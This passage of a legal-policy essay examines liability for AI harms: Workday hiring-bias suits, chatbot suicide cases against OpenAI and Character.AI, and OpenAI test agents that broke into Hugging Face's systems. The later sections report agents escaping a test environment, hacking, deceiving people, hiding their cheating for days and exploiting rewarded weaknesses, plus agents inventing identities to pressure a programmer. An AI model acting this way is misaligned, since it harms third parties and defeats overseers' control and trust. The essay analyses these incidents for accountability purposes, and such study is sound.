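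Nobody outside Workday knows whether its privileged bias tests found a disparity or a better model. Writers at one law firm advise other companies to put their lawyers in charge of bias testing, as Workday did. DLA Piper similarly suggests that employers in New York consider a privileged review of their existing audits. Companies may test more honestly if they know that claimants won't see the results, but applicants then lose much of the benefit of testing. A law that requires publication avoids this problem, at least for employers that obey it. Privilege also limits Workday's defence, because courts generally don't let a company rely on privileged tests while hiding the details.

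Beeler also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' data about applicants. Workday's standard contract gives customers ownership of that data (CDF Labor Law, 2026), so the court found that Workday did not control it. Yet some employers that received demands for the data replied that the applicants should get it from Workday. The problem of many hands therefore applies to evidence too. The applicants did win access to reports on the make-up of Workday's own workforce. Workday uses the same tools to hire its staff, so the reports might show whether it knew of possible disparities.

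On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the group of older applicants and to reject wider classes based on race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday argues that employers choose which features to switch on and how to use them, so a court would have to examine each job separately. It also argues that no evidence shows its AI scored most of the people who joined.

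That last point could be decisive, because an applicant whom the software never assessed has no claim about its assessments. Workday adds that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This argument is much less persuasive, because most applications fail anyway. It would be more useful to compare how often older and younger applicants failed, with and without the software. According to Workday, the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data the applicants had obtained did not record it. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

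## Is a chatbot's harmful answer a malfunction, a misuse or a design choice?

When an employer using Workday's software rejects an applicant, the two companies can blame each other. A company whose chatbot answers users directly has fewer others to blame, but it may still argue that the chatbot malfunctioned, that the user misused it, or even that the chatbot is responsible for its own answers.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot, he could travel first and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to refund him. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal member, Christopher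 Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and Rivers didn't need any to decide the case. The airline had made a false statement about its prices, and a customer had relied on it and lost money. Disputes are much harder to resolve when the chatbot's answers are not simply false and the harm resulted from something the user did.

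### Three accounts of one death

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April. His parents found months of conversations in which he had discussed suicide with the chatbot. In August 2025 they sued OpenAI, which developed ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

OpenAI first described the problem mainly as a malfunction. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published just after the Raines sued, the company wrote that its systems sometimes "did not behave as intended in sensitive situations". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The classifiers meant to block dangerous answers had also sometimes underestimated how serious a conversation was. OpenAI promised to work on both problems and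 to add parental controls.

In its formal answer to the lawsuit, filed that November, OpenAI put much more weight on misuse. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, the company argued that Adam had broken its terms of use and had deliberately worked around its safety filters by disguising his intentions. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) adds that OpenAI said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. OpenAI concluded that his death was "not caused by ChatGPT".

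The terms of use are the weaker part of this defence. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that OpenAI's policies prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, so the company evidently foresaw that use. In California, misuse defeats a product claim completely only if it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it, though lesser misuse can reduce the compensation. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Carrier Management (2025).

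The argument about causation is more serious. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act and been reluctant to hold anyone else liable for it. Both sides can cite the 100 referrals, which are evidence that the safeguard often worked, but also that the software had detected signs of danger many times and the conversations still went on.

The parents describe a design choice. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* calls the death "not a glitch" but the predictable result of features that OpenAI chose, including a memory that stored intimate details, human-like expressions of empathy, a tendency to flatter and agree, and persistent efforts to keep the conversation going. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI twice changed its rules for the model. ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, OpenAI allegedly replaced that rule with an instruction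 to give users "a space" to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation", while also not encouraging self-harm. In February 2025, it allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead.

According to the complaint, Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. His parents attribute the increase to the February change. The timing lends some support to this, but a teenager in growing distress might have turned to the chatbot more often under the old rules too.

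A harmful answer can be both a malfunction and a design choice. If safeguards weaken as conversations get longer, a company that makes its chatbot better at prolonging conversations also makes the safeguards more likely to fail. OpenAI denies that it wants to hold people's attention, but The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* describes a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 that listed "interactions with real people" among ChatGPT's competitors. This is some evidence of the company's aims, though a firm can compete for people's time without trying to make them dependent.

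### One statement, several uses

OpenAI's remark about long conversations was a plausible explanation that also served as a limited apology. The company wrote that "recent heartbreaking cases" weighed heavily on it and accepted that its software had fallen short, but it did not admit fault by anyone who worked there.

The same remark can be evidence against the company. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* treated it as an admission, and the Raines' lawyers could do the same. OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" about the weakness but did not say when. If it learned before April 2025, the Raines have a much better case that it should have warned parents or limited long conversations. But the remark proves little about what OpenAI knew beforehand if it learned from Adam's death and others like it. Earlier in August, OpenAI had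 also written that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency", again leaving it unclear when the company knew. Internal test results and emails could show when OpenAI learned of both problems.

California generally bars jurors from treating a later repair as proof of negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to fix things. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's supreme court held that this rule does not cover strict liability claims. Whether ChatGPT counts as a product could therefore affect what jurors may conclude from the safeguards OpenAI added after Adam died.

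No court has yet decided that question for ChatGPT. In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy grouped the Raines' case with 11 others in February, over the Raines' objection, and paused them all until a trial judge took over. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would defeat the strict liability claims but not the negligence claims. There was still no reported ruling on this point or trial date. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked people to reserve judgment because initial filings often leave out important circumstances. That request is reasonable because most of what the public knows about Adam's conversations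 comes from excerpts that one side or the other selected.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

An earlier case raised the question of whether a chatbot is a product. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. The defendants argued that the chatbot was a service whose output the First Amendment protects, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*.

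In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product so far as the claims concerned defects in the app, and not the ideas or expressions within it. A missing age check would clearly count as a defect in the app. It is harder to classify an affectionate sentence that the company's own model composed for one boy, and the distinction between design and content that helped people sue social media companies is less useful here. (Section 230 is less of an obstacle, though, because no other user wrote the sentence.)

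Conway's ruling on speech was narrower than many reports implied. She was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", which left her free to decide otherwise later. Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, said the ruling established that the outputs "are not protected speech". Conway also did not have to decide whether the app was defective or had contributed to Sewell's death.

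No judge or jury will decide those questions in Garcia's case, because Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms. Character.AI had already barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. The lawsuits probably did a good deal to change company conduct, but they produced no public finding about who was responsible, and Conway's ruling does not bind the California judges who have to decide the same question about ChatGPT.

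### More plaintiffs and more theories

The later suits involve much more than teenage suicide. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge has let a suit proceed which alleges that ChatGPT played a role when a man killed his mother and then himself. In a separate suit, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack at Florida State University that killed her husband. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

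The state of Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the October suits mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were not. The states cite ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. As in New Mexico's case against Meta, a state suing over deception may not need to prove that the software is a product. But it must show that the company's assurances were misleading, so OpenAI's published accounts of its safeguards could matter in these cases too.

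### Can responsibility be traced through the layers?

In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) looks for a principle shared by the many legal theories in use. Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, published the paper in October in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. He is not a neutral observer, since he discloses that he has given expert testimony in litigation over social media and AI, and he thanks Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for some of the families suing OpenAI.

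Engineers give a model a mathematical goal, called an objective function, and training adjusts the model until it scores well. A language model usually learns first to predict the next piece of text, and its developers then reward the kinds of answer that people prefer. Somebody has to choose each objective before the model can learn anything. Hilbert infers from this that every output reflects human intentions, which he sorts into five layers. The last column applies his scheme to the Raine case.

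| Layer | Who decides | What it could cover in the Raine case |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | Investors and developer | What kinds of answer training rewarded |
| 1. Training | Developer | How well safety training held up in long conversations |
| 2. Deployment | Provider | Memory, and when to end a conversation |
| 3. Use | User | What Adam asked and how he explained it |
| 4. Continuing care | User and operator | Whether anyone acted on signs of danger |

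The argument that somebody chose the chatbot's design is a good answer to anyone who claims, as Air Canada seemed to, that a chatbot acts on its own. It is a much weaker argument that the company did anything wrong, because somebody also designs kitchen knives, which can cause harm without the maker being at fault. Hilbert accepts that developers rarely intend a particular harmful answer, but he thinks they should be liable if their decisions made that category of harm a foreseeable risk.

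Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. Suppose an ordinary die causes damage whenever the same number comes up five times in a row. The manufacturer can't tell which customer will suffer, but it can calculate that this will happen in an average of one in 1,296 sets of five rolls, or about 0.08%. (Hilbert gives 0.01%, which is roughly the chance for one particular number.) The manufacturer could be at fault for not warning people or not choosing a safer design, even though it didn't intend the damage.

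A developer has to test a chatbot to find the odds of a harmful answer, because it can't calculate them as it could for a fair die. Users can also change those odds by steering the conversation. What OpenAI should have foreseen therefore depends on what its tests found, or what more testing would have found.

A company can choose an objective without intending its results. In April 2025, two weeks after Adam's death, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company began withdrawing it within days. It later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings, which had weakened another signal that kept flattery in check. Probably nobody at OpenAI wanted this, but some testers had said that the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, and it is not very surprising that people reward flattery. Holding the company responsible seems fair because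 the result was foreseeable, and courts already consider foreseeability in negligence cases. The fact that someone chose the objective would mainly help a court identify whom to question.

Hilbert tries to broaden what counts as intended by quoting the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who argued that people intend the means they choose as well as the end. If OpenAI fostered emotional dependence to keep people talking, as the Raines allege, on this view it intended the dependence. It still would not have intended anyone's death, because a death was not a means of keeping people talking.

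It is also unclear how precisely a company must foresee the harm. In the Florida State case, OpenAI argues that it could not have known about this gunman. Hilbert would reply that it could have known some users would plan violence. He is probably right, but courts also ask what the company could reasonably have done, and a duty to investigate every worrying conversation would mean reading many innocent people's messages.

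Dividing fault is even harder. Hilbert would assign more responsibility to people whose intentions were more specific. In a suicide case, the person with the most specific intention is often the one who died, so this rule could support OpenAI's misuse defence. Hilbert can answer that a company remains liable if its safeguards were inadequate, but then the case depends far more on the quality of the safeguards than on whose intention was most specific.

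In the Raine case, one company set the objective, trained the model and ran the service. Suppose instead that one firm supplied the data, a second trained the model, a third adapted it and a fourth put it in an app, and that a user suffered $10 million of harm. Hilbert's layers would help a jury find the decisions that mattered, but would not help it decide whether the firm that trained the model should pay $2 million or $6 million. He acknowledges this gap and suggests borrowing from American pollution law, which can make each contributor prove its own share, or from the national vaccine fund, which compensates people out of a tax on each dose. He sees such funds as a supplement to lawsuits. That is sensible, because a fund can pay people without anyone finding out whose decision caused the harm.

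### Safety and accountability

In *Safety Theater in Anthropomorphic AI*, Maeda and Buening (2026) focus more on how people describe chatbots that behave like humans than on who is at fault. They distinguish a "safety" narrative, in which harms are malfunctions or user errors to be addressed through better engineering and disclosure, from an "accountability" narrative, in which harms are structural and the remedy is oversight from outside the company. By this classification, OpenAI's August post and its November court filing both fit the safety narrative, even though OpenAI blamed the software in the first and the user in the second.

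Maeda and Buening argue that a chatbot can harm people by doing what its makers want, but more intensely as the user becomes more attached, which they call "harm creep". They suspect that safety measures can make it worse, since training a chatbot to respond more warmly may strengthen the attachment while the company leaves users responsible for what follows. The rule change of May 2024 is a possible example. OpenAI could present supportive conversation as safer than a blunt refusal, but the Raines consider supportive conversation part of the defect. Which is safer is partly an empirical question, because a refusal might protect some people and leave others feeling dismissed when they most need an answer.

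OpenAI can fairly say that some of these failures were unintended and that only engineers can fix them. Engineers would not learn from an award of damages how to stop safety training from weakening after hundreds of messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced the responses that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. For suicide and self-harm, The Decoder reports that acceptable answers rose from 77% to 91%. In 2026 OpenAI reported a further 39% improvement in such cases from giving the model short summaries of earlier warning signs. These summaries are aimed at risks that build up gradually, which suggests that engineering can deal with more than isolated faults.

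Success of this kind may also help the families, who can ask why OpenAI did not do the work sooner. Hilbert cites a child-safety benchmark on which GPT-4o scored 8% for handling emotional grooming and manipulation. GPT-5.2 scored 90% in December 2025, but GPT-5.4 fell back to 77% three months later. He concludes that such scores reflect business choices rather than technical limits. Methods developed after GPT-4o's release could explain some of the rise, but they would not explain the fall.

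These figures don't show whether Maeda and Buening are right about attachment. OpenAI reported that acceptable answers about emotional dependence rose from 50% to 97%, but it decides what counts as acceptable, and a chatbot could give acceptable answers while its users grew more attached to it. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people for months, and OpenAI has most of the records they would need.

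## Who is responsible when an AI agent acts against its maker's intentions?

A chatbot mainly affects its user, but an AI agent carries out tasks on other computer systems, so it can also harm people who have never used it or accepted its terms. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to do this, but OpenAI had built them, set the test and reduced the models' usual safeguards for it.

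### How people described the breach

Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". That description was accurate, but it also suited Hugging Face, because a company looks less careless if its attacker was something new.

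On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) admitted its part in what it called "an unprecedented cyber incident". It wrote that the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving a test of their hacking ability and had broken into Hugging Face to cheat. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the breach a "warning shot" about agents that can "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

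In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, the law professor Klonick (2026) quotes Dan Guido of the security company Trail of Bits, who described "a containment failure" in a test that OpenAI ran with its safety measures off. Jake Williams of the security firm IANS Research noted that when a company says its model escaped, it may be admitting that it built the test environment wrong.

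Safety researchers focused more on how the agents had behaved. Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, told a Senate subcommittee that about 700 of roughly 10,000 agents took part in the breach. He added that agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, another testing organisation, told the senators that some models already knowingly deceive people to pursue other goals.

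These descriptions can all be true, since agents can have a tendency to cheat and the company testing them can also fail to contain them. But Guido's description leads people to ask who approved the test environment, while Painter's leads them to ask why training produced agents that behave this way. OpenAI's phrase "no human directed" is also true, but a reader could easily take it to mean that no human was at fault.

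### Does "going rogue" excuse the company?

Klonick argues that OpenAI's apology also served as an advertisement, because it presented a failure of control as proof of how capable the models were. She doesn't suggest that OpenAI staged the breach. She uses the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for warning about a technology while accepting its makers' grandest claims. Klonick worries that legislators will try to restrain a supposedly unstoppable machine when the evidence points to an ordinary firm that cut corners.

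Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, calls talk of autonomy "a convenient framing" that lets OpenAI absolve itself while making its models seem powerful. She says the company "just didn't do the basics". Her criticism extends the old complaint about blaming the computer to systems that appear to have a will of their own.

*‘Going rogue’* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth as saying that phrases like "going rogue" make AI harder to control, and that in a case involving Anthropic's models the agents did "exactly what human beings told them to do". That is too strong if Seth meant the case that Ahmed goes on to describe. Britain's AI Security Institute found that agents running on an Anthropic model had, "without specific prompting", invented online identities to pressure a programmer into accepting malicious code. People chose the agents' task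 and what they could access, but apparently nobody told them to do that.

OpenAI also deserves some defence. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) attributes the phrase "went rogue" to the company, but OpenAI's July post does not use it. The same post disclosed that the models were running with reduced safeguards, the fact OpenAI's critics rely on most.

Calling AI "rogue" hasn't protected OpenAI in Washington either. At a Senate hearing in September with "Rogue AI" in its title, the chairman, Josh Hawley, argued that developers should pay for the damage. "At the end of the day, they're a product," he said, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

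Klonick's concern about the wrong remedy has more support. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models. On 27 June, a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents. On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A kill switch would have done little then, because the staff saw no reason to use it. But the bill would also make companies report safety incidents, which Klonick also recommends.

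### The critics' explanation is technical too

"Containment failure" and "autonomous agent" are both technical framings. Guido attributes the harm to a weak safeguard and OpenAI attributes it mainly to the models' behaviour, but engineers could investigate either explanation. Guido's explanation points towards the firm because people design, approve and monitor a test environment. This case therefore does not show that critics of the company should avoid engineering explanations.

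Klonick concludes that the models escaped "because someone left the door open". The day before she published, OpenAI said that the test environment gave the models no direct internet access. So OpenAI had at least restricted their access, and the engineering question is whether it had secured the environment well enough for models it knew to be good at hacking.

Blaming a weak test environment can also overlook failures within the company. OpenAI reported that one of its teams had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May, but that the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not understand how serious the agents' behaviour was. A stronger test environment would not by itself correct this failure of communication. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, gives a fully institutional explanation in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties,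 and Other Equitable Relief*, blaming "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development" over safety. He has yet to prove this, and the poor communication that OpenAI described could also occur in a company that cared a great deal about safety.

### Why known tendencies increase the duty of care

The law on dangerous animals suggests that a maker would still be responsible for a machine with a will of its own, although critics of the word "rogue" fear that such a machine will make its maker look innocent. Under traditional American law, the keeper of a wild animal is generally liable for the harm it does, even if the keeper was careful, because such animals are known to be hard to control. A zoo can't defend itself by saying that its tiger attacked on its own initiative. A dog's owner can become liable in a similar way after learning that the dog bites.

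The law does not treat an AI agent as an animal, but some of this reasoning also applies to negligence. A developer that knows its agents tend to cheat can hardly claim to be surprised when they cheat, and it should take more care because of what it knows. Safety researchers' descriptions of those tendencies could therefore be used as evidence against the developer.

Much of this evidence comes from OpenAI itself. Axios reports that during one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit weaknesses in their surroundings when their proper tools failed, and that OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded them for it. This fits Hilbert's argument that a model's behaviour reflects objectives somebody chose, although nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted this result. OpenAI also reported that its agents rarely gave up and that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test.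 Some of those tasks may have been impossible, and OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards while they attempted them.

OpenAI conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The qualification is fair, because a security team may receive many alerts, and the one that mattered looks far more obvious to a jury that knows what happened next. OpenAI's defence would be stronger if its staff had followed a sensible procedure for deciding which alerts to pursue.

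Bonta cites the models' behaviour as evidence of what OpenAI should have expected, and does not accept it as an excuse. He dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew its models could take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions" to complete their tasks.

OpenAI replies that California has singled it out over a problem that every major developer faces, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic and Meta have said that their own models hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI's complaint may be fair, but it is a weak defence to negligence, because a whole industry can be careless, as Judge Hand pointed out in the case of the tugboats without radios, and because such breaches become easier to foresee the more often they happen.

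### The problem of intent

Criminal law is harder to apply. If an employee hacks a competitor to help their employer, prosecutors can prove the employee's intent and, in many cases, hold the company responsible for it. The OpenAI staff who ran the test apparently intended only to measure the models' abilities, and the agents that did the hacking cannot have criminal intent under the law. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, so prosecutors might have nobody to charge.

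Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an agent could do something that would be criminal if a person did it, yet nobody would be liable under current law. He may well be right about criminal law, but the gap is smaller in civil cases. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that people could already use state negligence and product liability law, as well as laws against unfair or deceptive practices.

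Negligence seems the most promising of these for a company in Hugging Face's position. Product liability fits less well, because the model that did most of the damage was for internal research and OpenAI had never sold it. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin proposed classifying AI systems as products (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). That could help a customer whose AI system was defective, but would less obviously help a stranger harmed during a test.

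To prove negligence, an injured company must show what reasonable care required, but the industry has few settled standards for testing agents. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its developers. Anat Lior of Drexel University adds that courts don't always need to understand how a model works internally. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer that something was wrong with the car, much as the jurors in *Escola* could infer carelessness from an exploding bottle. Similarly, a court might infer that a test was badly run if hundreds of agents left it and attacked another company.

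### What California stopped companies from arguing

In California, a company sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system it "developed, modified, or used" may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rule, passed as AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026 as Civil Code section 1714.46.

The law settles a question that had rarely come up. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) acknowledges that no defendant had succeeded with this argument, and gives the Air Canada chatbot case as an example of a failed attempt. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, admitted that the law would not make a case easier to prove. The injured person must still establish every part of the claim.

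Business groups objected that the bill might stop companies from presenting any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The enacted law addresses this by still allowing companies to present three kinds of evidence.

First, a company can still argue that its agent didn't cause the damage, or that the damage would have happened anyway. This seems a poor defence for OpenAI, which has admitted that its agents broke in, but it could matter if several attackers had entered the same system.

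OpenAI is barred from arguing in court that it is not responsible because the agents acted on their own. It can still argue that no careful company would have expected agents to act as these did. This foreseeability argument rests on nearly the same facts, but it helps the person suing because OpenAI must discuss what it knew, including the warnings in May and June.

The company can also present evidence that somebody else was partly to blame (comparative fault). OpenAI could point to weaknesses in other companies' software or in Hugging Face's own security. AB 316 rules out assigning fault to the machine, but it doesn't specify who should take on the machine's share of the blame. Some mock jurors gave that share to the victim or the user.

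### When the developer and the deployer are different

OpenAI both built and ran the agents, so nobody has to decide which role mattered more. Responsibility will be harder to assign when different parties fill those roles. Axios describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. The person who lost the place could blame the user, the company that offered the agent or the developer of the model behind it. Kate Crawford, an AI researcher at the University of Southern California whom Ahmed quotes, calls such uncertainty "accountability laundering", because each party can say that nobody yet knows who is responsible.

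Colorado adopted a rule in 2026 that divides fault between developers and deployers. This makes sense when both contributed, for instance if a developer sold an agent with a known tendency to break into systems and a business then gave it unsupervised access to customers' accounts. A court would have to compare what each knew and what each could have done about it. The developer probably knows more about the model, while the deployer knows more about the task and the people it could affect.

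Dividing fault does not ensure that the victim is paid in full. Suppose an agent causes $100,000 of damage, and a court assigns 60% of the fault to the developer and 40% to a deployer that has gone bankrupt. If each owes only its own share, the victim receives $60,000. Under the revised European directive, where it applies, the victim could claim the full amount from the developer, which would then absorb the deployer's $40,000.

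### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the group relies on California's hacking law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone to access it. LASST cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from arguing in its defense that the agents did the hacking.

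The hardest part of this case is probably proving that OpenAI acted "knowingly". AB 316 takes away a defence, but LASST must still show that OpenAI had the knowledge the hacking law requires. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the group alleges that the company knew its agents were out of control and failed to rein them in. The warnings in May and June partly support this, but OpenAI could have known that its agents had reached the internet without knowing that they would enter Hugging Face's systems.

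LASST may also have to explain why it is entitled to sue, since the agents did not break into its own computers. AB 316 applies to AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", a condition that an advocacy group could find hard to meet. Hugging Face would be a more natural plaintiff, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to its models for defending against hackers.

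The group is seeking a court order against further unauthorised access, not damages. Such an order would forbid something OpenAI says it never meant to do, so its value would depend on whether the court also required particular safeguards. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" but accepts that the breach was serious. The case is still pending.

California's own lawsuit, which Bonta filed on 16 November, avoids the problem of intent more neatly. He accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about how safely it tested its models. The second claim resembles New Mexico's deception case against Meta because it concerns what the company told the public, not what the agents meant to do. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its tests but learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

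OpenAI gave a different account of the discovery in its August post, saying that its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and that investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. In both accounts, Hugging Face found the intrusion first, and OpenAI did not understand what its agents had done until days afterwards. That is awkward for a company that had promised constant oversight, though the court will have to examine exactly what it promised.

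Bonta wants an injunction, the surrender of any improper profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total would depend on how the court counted violations. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. If each loss of control were one violation, the penalty for 80 would be $200,000, but if the court counted a million misled users separately, it would be $2.5 billion. The suit is at an early stage, and no court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

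### Should Congress change the rule?

Two proposals in Congress would reduce the importance of intent. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes one of them, the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill by Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat. It would amend the federal hacking law so that operators and developers of agents could face criminal charges and civil claims. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage by hacking.

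Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has gone further with a draft called the CLAIM Act. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Those third parties would include companies that never bought or used the agent that harmed them.

| Rule | What must be shown about the developer | Status in early December 2026 |
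|---|---|---|
| Federal hacking law | It intended the unauthorised access | In force |
| State negligence law | It failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm | In force |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | It lacked reasonable safeguards, and knew or should have known that its agent could hack | Pending in the Senate since about 1 October |
| Trahan's CLAIM Act | Its agent caused the harm, even if it took reasonable care | Draft released in October |

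The Hawley–Murphy bill would suit the Hugging Face case well. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so it could not deny knowing that they might be able to, and the dispute would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable. The words "should have known" also keep a developer from protecting itself by never testing for hacking ability. The main objection is that the bill attaches criminal penalties to something close to ordinary carelessness, and Murphy has suggested that executives could go to prison. Congress could reserve the criminal penalties for developers that ignored a danger they actually knew about.

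Under Trahan's draft, courts would not have to decide what counts as reasonable testing, and developers would have to pay even for breaches that no sensible precaution could have prevented. That seems easier to justify for a deliberate test of hacking ability, which exposes strangers to a danger they did not accept, than for an agent that books fitness classes. Ohm favours a narrower version, with strict liability only when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. This would probably not have covered the Hugging Face breach.

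The White House says it prefers liability to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". On 29 September, AI executives signed a set of safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding", a status that gives nobody a right to sue. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force has since told companies to report incidents and repair the harm, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a false tip to the police during a test.

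This approach is defensible because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them without waiting for a regulator to tell it how. But it works only if the law makes somebody pay. If Weil is right about the gaps, the administration's own policy gives it a reason to support something like the Hawley–Murphy bill. Hawley still disagrees with the White House and much of his party, who worry that regulation would help China catch up.

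### Investigations and undetected breaches

Consumer protection agencies can act without waiting for Congress. The US Federal Trade Commission enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices, which Ohm mentioned to the senators as one basis for holding AI companies to account. Like California, the commission could ask whether a company's assurances were deceptive without proving that anyone intended a hack. A coalition of state attorneys general argues that OpenAI may already have broken consumer protection and privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

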